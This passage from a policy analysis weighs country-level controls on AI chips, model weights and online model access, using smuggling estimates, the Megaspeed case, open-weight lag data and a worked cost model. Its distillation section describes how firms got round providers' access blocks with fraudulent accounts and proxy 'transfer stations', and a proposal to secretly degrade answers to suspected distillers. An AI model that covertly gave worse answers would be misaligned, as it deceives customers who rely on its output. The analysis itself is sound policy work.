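The estimate combines two methods. One starts from alleged diversions and adjusts for undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk earlier estimated 452,000, building on work by the think tank CNAS. Epoch AI also drew on the CNAS study for its market model, so these figures are not fully independent.

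New evidence may lower Epoch AI's total for chips allegedly diverted to China, which treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 prosecutors alleged that the defendants in the Supermicro case had diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. If the two cases involve some of the same servers, Epoch AI counted them twice. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also in the Supermicro total, the combined figure would fall from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

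The harm also depends on what Chinese users did with the chips and what they would have used instead, which a chip count doesn't measure. A smuggled chip does less additional harm if the buyer could have bought a similar one legally, and US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). But Epoch AI thinks that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, for which the January 2026 rule keeps a presumption of denial.

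### The Megaspeed investigation

The Megaspeed case shows how long a grade can lag behind the evidence. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the dates. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The United States added Singapore to its licence list 17 months later.

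During those months, Nvidia's refusal to sell limited the damage more than Singapore's grade did, since the grade still let other Singaporean companies buy chips freely. That supports grading companies, at least once investigators know which one to worry about. An earlier licence requirement might not have exposed the scheme. Prosecutors allege that Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, financed servers for Megaspeed and used companies he controlled to hide who the orders were for (Scribner 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*), so a licensing officer would have seen the name of a front company.

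The other two defendants are a co-founder of the server manufacturer and one of its sales managers. If the allegations are true, part of the weakness was inside the United States, a country that no American list grades. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. One of the three defendants is awaiting trial and the other two are fugitives, so a court may not test much of the evidence soon.

The smaller cases also suggest a gap in the current list. Vietnam and Malaysia now need licences because of their location, but India, the third transit country in C4ADS's shipment data, doesn't. Fifty shipments across three countries are too few to justify restricting India, though they are a good reason to look at its customs records.

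### Distillation through trusted countries

The assumed ratio for online use may be too low, because some of what users take is hard to get back. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling this extraction "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

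A company that has collected millions of answers keeps them after the supplier closes its accounts. Online access is therefore less reversible than it looks, which is a reason to set the cut-off below 50 per cent. It is uncertain how long the gain lasts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. The Chinese embassy rejected the agencies' allegations as an attack on China's development in AI.

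But stricter country grades would not have done much to stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic already refused to serve users in China, so they had graded the right country as unsafe. The Chinese companies got round this with fraudulent accounts, resellers that strip out identifying information, and proxy services known as transfer stations, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. When a supplier blocked one route, the companies switched automatically to another. If Anthropic had cut off the countries where the proxies appeared to be, it would have lost honest customers there while the proxies moved elsewhere.

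The agencies instead suggested that suppliers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. This creates a new kind of wrongful restriction. A hospital that loses access knows it and can complain, but a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and might rely on them. Suppliers would rarely learn that they had suspected the wrong customer, so they would probably underestimate how often this happened.

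### What wrongful restrictions have cost

There is much less evidence about losses on this side. The clearest case for users is the June 2026 order, which cut off foreign users of Fable 5 for nineteen days. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Nobody seems to have estimated their losses. The closest measured example is still the fall in capital flows after grey-listing, and its size is disputed.

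How much defenders lose without access to the best models depends on what they can use instead. In July 2026, British and American testers tried AI models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The best closed models fully exploited an average of 20 flaws, which would let an attacker run any program. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fully exploited none. A security team limited to Kimi K3 would have had a poor idea of which flaws to fix first.

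Even so, most organisations would probably not have lost much in a few weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful intrusions still result from basic failings, such as unpatched systems, and that AI may already be finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them. A better model doesn't help a hospital that is months behind on its updates. It matters more to the maintainers of widely used software. Their fixes protect everyone else, which is a good argument for exempting them from a country grade.

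Harithas valued a middle-tier country's allocation under the 2025 rule at about $1.25 billion. If buyers in one such country had wanted twice the allocation, American companies could have lost up to roughly $1.25 billion in sales. The loss would have been smaller in practice, because chips were scarce and a supplier could often have sold them to somebody else. The buyers would still have gone without the extra chips.

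Manufacturers earn money even on smuggled chips, so sales figures are a poor guide to which error is worse. Researchers have estimated how many chips reached the wrong users, but not the harm done with them. For wrongful restrictions they have estimated neither the quantity nor the harm, so any ratio of H to B is still a judgement.

### How long denial works

A restriction on a closed model achieves less if an equally capable model will soon be free to download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until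 somebody releases a better open-weight model.

The gap in hacking ability is wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups tested different models in different ways, so it's hard to say whether the gap has started to grow again. An average can also hide a longer delay for the hardest skills, such as fully exploiting the browser flaws.

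Denying a country a closed model therefore delays its access to a given ability by perhaps three to seven months, if it has the chips to run the open-weight alternative. The value of that delay depends on the danger. If a model could help someone make a weapon, the delay gives governments a few months to prepare, after which the restriction has little further effect. A contest between hackers and defenders depends on who has the better model at the time, so a country that is always six months behind is at a lasting disadvantage.

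Open-weight models have also made some attacks cheap. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Officials can't prevent that by grading countries. AISI calls the risk of misuse from open weights "persistent and irreversible", as quoted in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

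This weakens the argument for a 1 per cent cut-off on closed weights. A stolen copy adds little once anyone can download an equally good model, so most of the harm from the theft would last months instead of forever. But a wrongful refusal would also deny a country the benefits for only months. If both losses shrink in proportion, the cut-off stays the same and each error matters less. The low cut-off is still justified where a thief could do lasting damage within those months or use the stolen model to develop a stronger one.

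The gap also depends partly on the restrictions themselves. If distillation is as important as the American agencies believe, suppliers could make open-weight models fall further behind by stopping it, and denying countries access would then work for longer.

Chips are much harder to replace. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. A country that loses access to American chips could be short of computing power for years. This makes both errors more harmful, since diverted chips are more valuable to the people who get them and honest buyers who are refused have nowhere else to buy.

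### Four countries under four schemes

A small example shows how much the design of the tiers matters. Every number in it is an assumption. Arda and Belan are as before, Ceren is middling, and Dovar is a police state. The table gives the probability that each is unsafe for three channels. (Rented computing power is left out to keep the example short.)

| | Chips | Model weights | Online use |
|---|---|---|---|
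| Arda | 20% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Belan | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Ceren | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| Dovar | 50% | 80% | 40% |

For chips, B is $100 million a year and H is $900 million. For online use, both are $100 million. For weights, B is $10 million because few buyers need their own copy, and H is $990 million because a leak is very costly.

A country can get any share, a, of the chips or online use it wants. The expected cost is:

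Cost = p × H × a² + (1 − p) × B × (1 − a)²

The squares mean that one large error costs more than several small ones. That seems reasonable, because a country's first chips are usually its most useful and a large cluster is more dangerous than a small one. (Without the squares, all or nothing would always be cheapest and a sliding scale would have no advantage.) The share with the lowest cost is:

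a = (1 − p)B / ((1 − p)B + pH)

This gives half access to a country exactly at the decision rule's cut-off, more to safer countries and less to riskier ones. Each country still gets either full access to the weights or none.

The first scheme gives each country one grade and puts it in one of three tiers, which allow all, half or none of the chips and online use the country wants. The second has seven tiers, which range from none to all in steps of a sixth. In both, only countries in the top tier get weights, and officials put each country in the tier with the smallest overall loss. The third scheme keeps three tiers but has a separate list for each channel. The fourth uses the formula for chips and online use, and a 1 per cent cut-off for weights.

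| Cost in $ million a year | One grade, three tiers | One grade, seven tiers | Separate lists, three tiers | Separate sliding scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arda | 100 | 100 | 75 | 65 |
| Belan | 67 | 43 | 47 | 40 |
| Ceren | 80 | 77 | 75 | 71 |
| Dovar | 112 | 92 | 77 | 71 |
| Total | 359 | 312 | 274 | 247 |

The separate sliding scales produce the smallest losses, but a simple three-tier list for each channel achieves most of the gain and does better than a single grade with seven tiers. Finer tiers preserve more of the variation between countries, which helps Belan because half access is far too little for it. They don't help Arda, which should get almost full online access but less than a third of the chips it wants, because no single grade can give it both.

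The figures leave out the cost of running each scheme. Moving from separate lists to sliding scales would save only $27 million a year across the four countries, and extra disputes over scores could easily cancel that saving. The ranking would also change if the channels were more alike. Separate lists would gain nothing over a single list if, in every channel, each country had the same risk and H were the same multiple of B.

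### If the graded country's losses count too

In these figures, B includes only the grading country's own losses, such as sales and goodwill. If each restricted country loses three times as much, and a dollar lost there counts the same as a dollar lost in the United States, B is four times as large. The cut-off then rises from 10 to 31 per cent for chips, from 1 to about 4 per cent for weights, and from 50 to 80 per cent for online use.

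The four schemes stay in the same order, at $720 million, $648 million, $571 million and $509 million, but the countries' tiers change. Under the single grade with three tiers, Arda, Belan and Ceren would move from the middle tier to the top, and Dovar from the bottom to the middle. Belan would then receive model weights despite a 10 per cent risk of a leak, because officials couldn't give it enough chips any other way.

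Including the restricted countries' own losses also changes the ranking of the errors. In the example with 190 countries, the test's 18 false alarms and two missed countries did equal total damage without those losses when H was nine times B. With them, the false alarms do four times as much damage as the misses, and for chips the test would be no better than trusting every country.

An official could object that this counts only one group of outsiders. Attackers with a stolen model might strike hospitals in Brazil or banks in Kenya, and if losses abroad count, so do the losses from those attacks. If including them made H four times as large, every cut-off would return to its original value.
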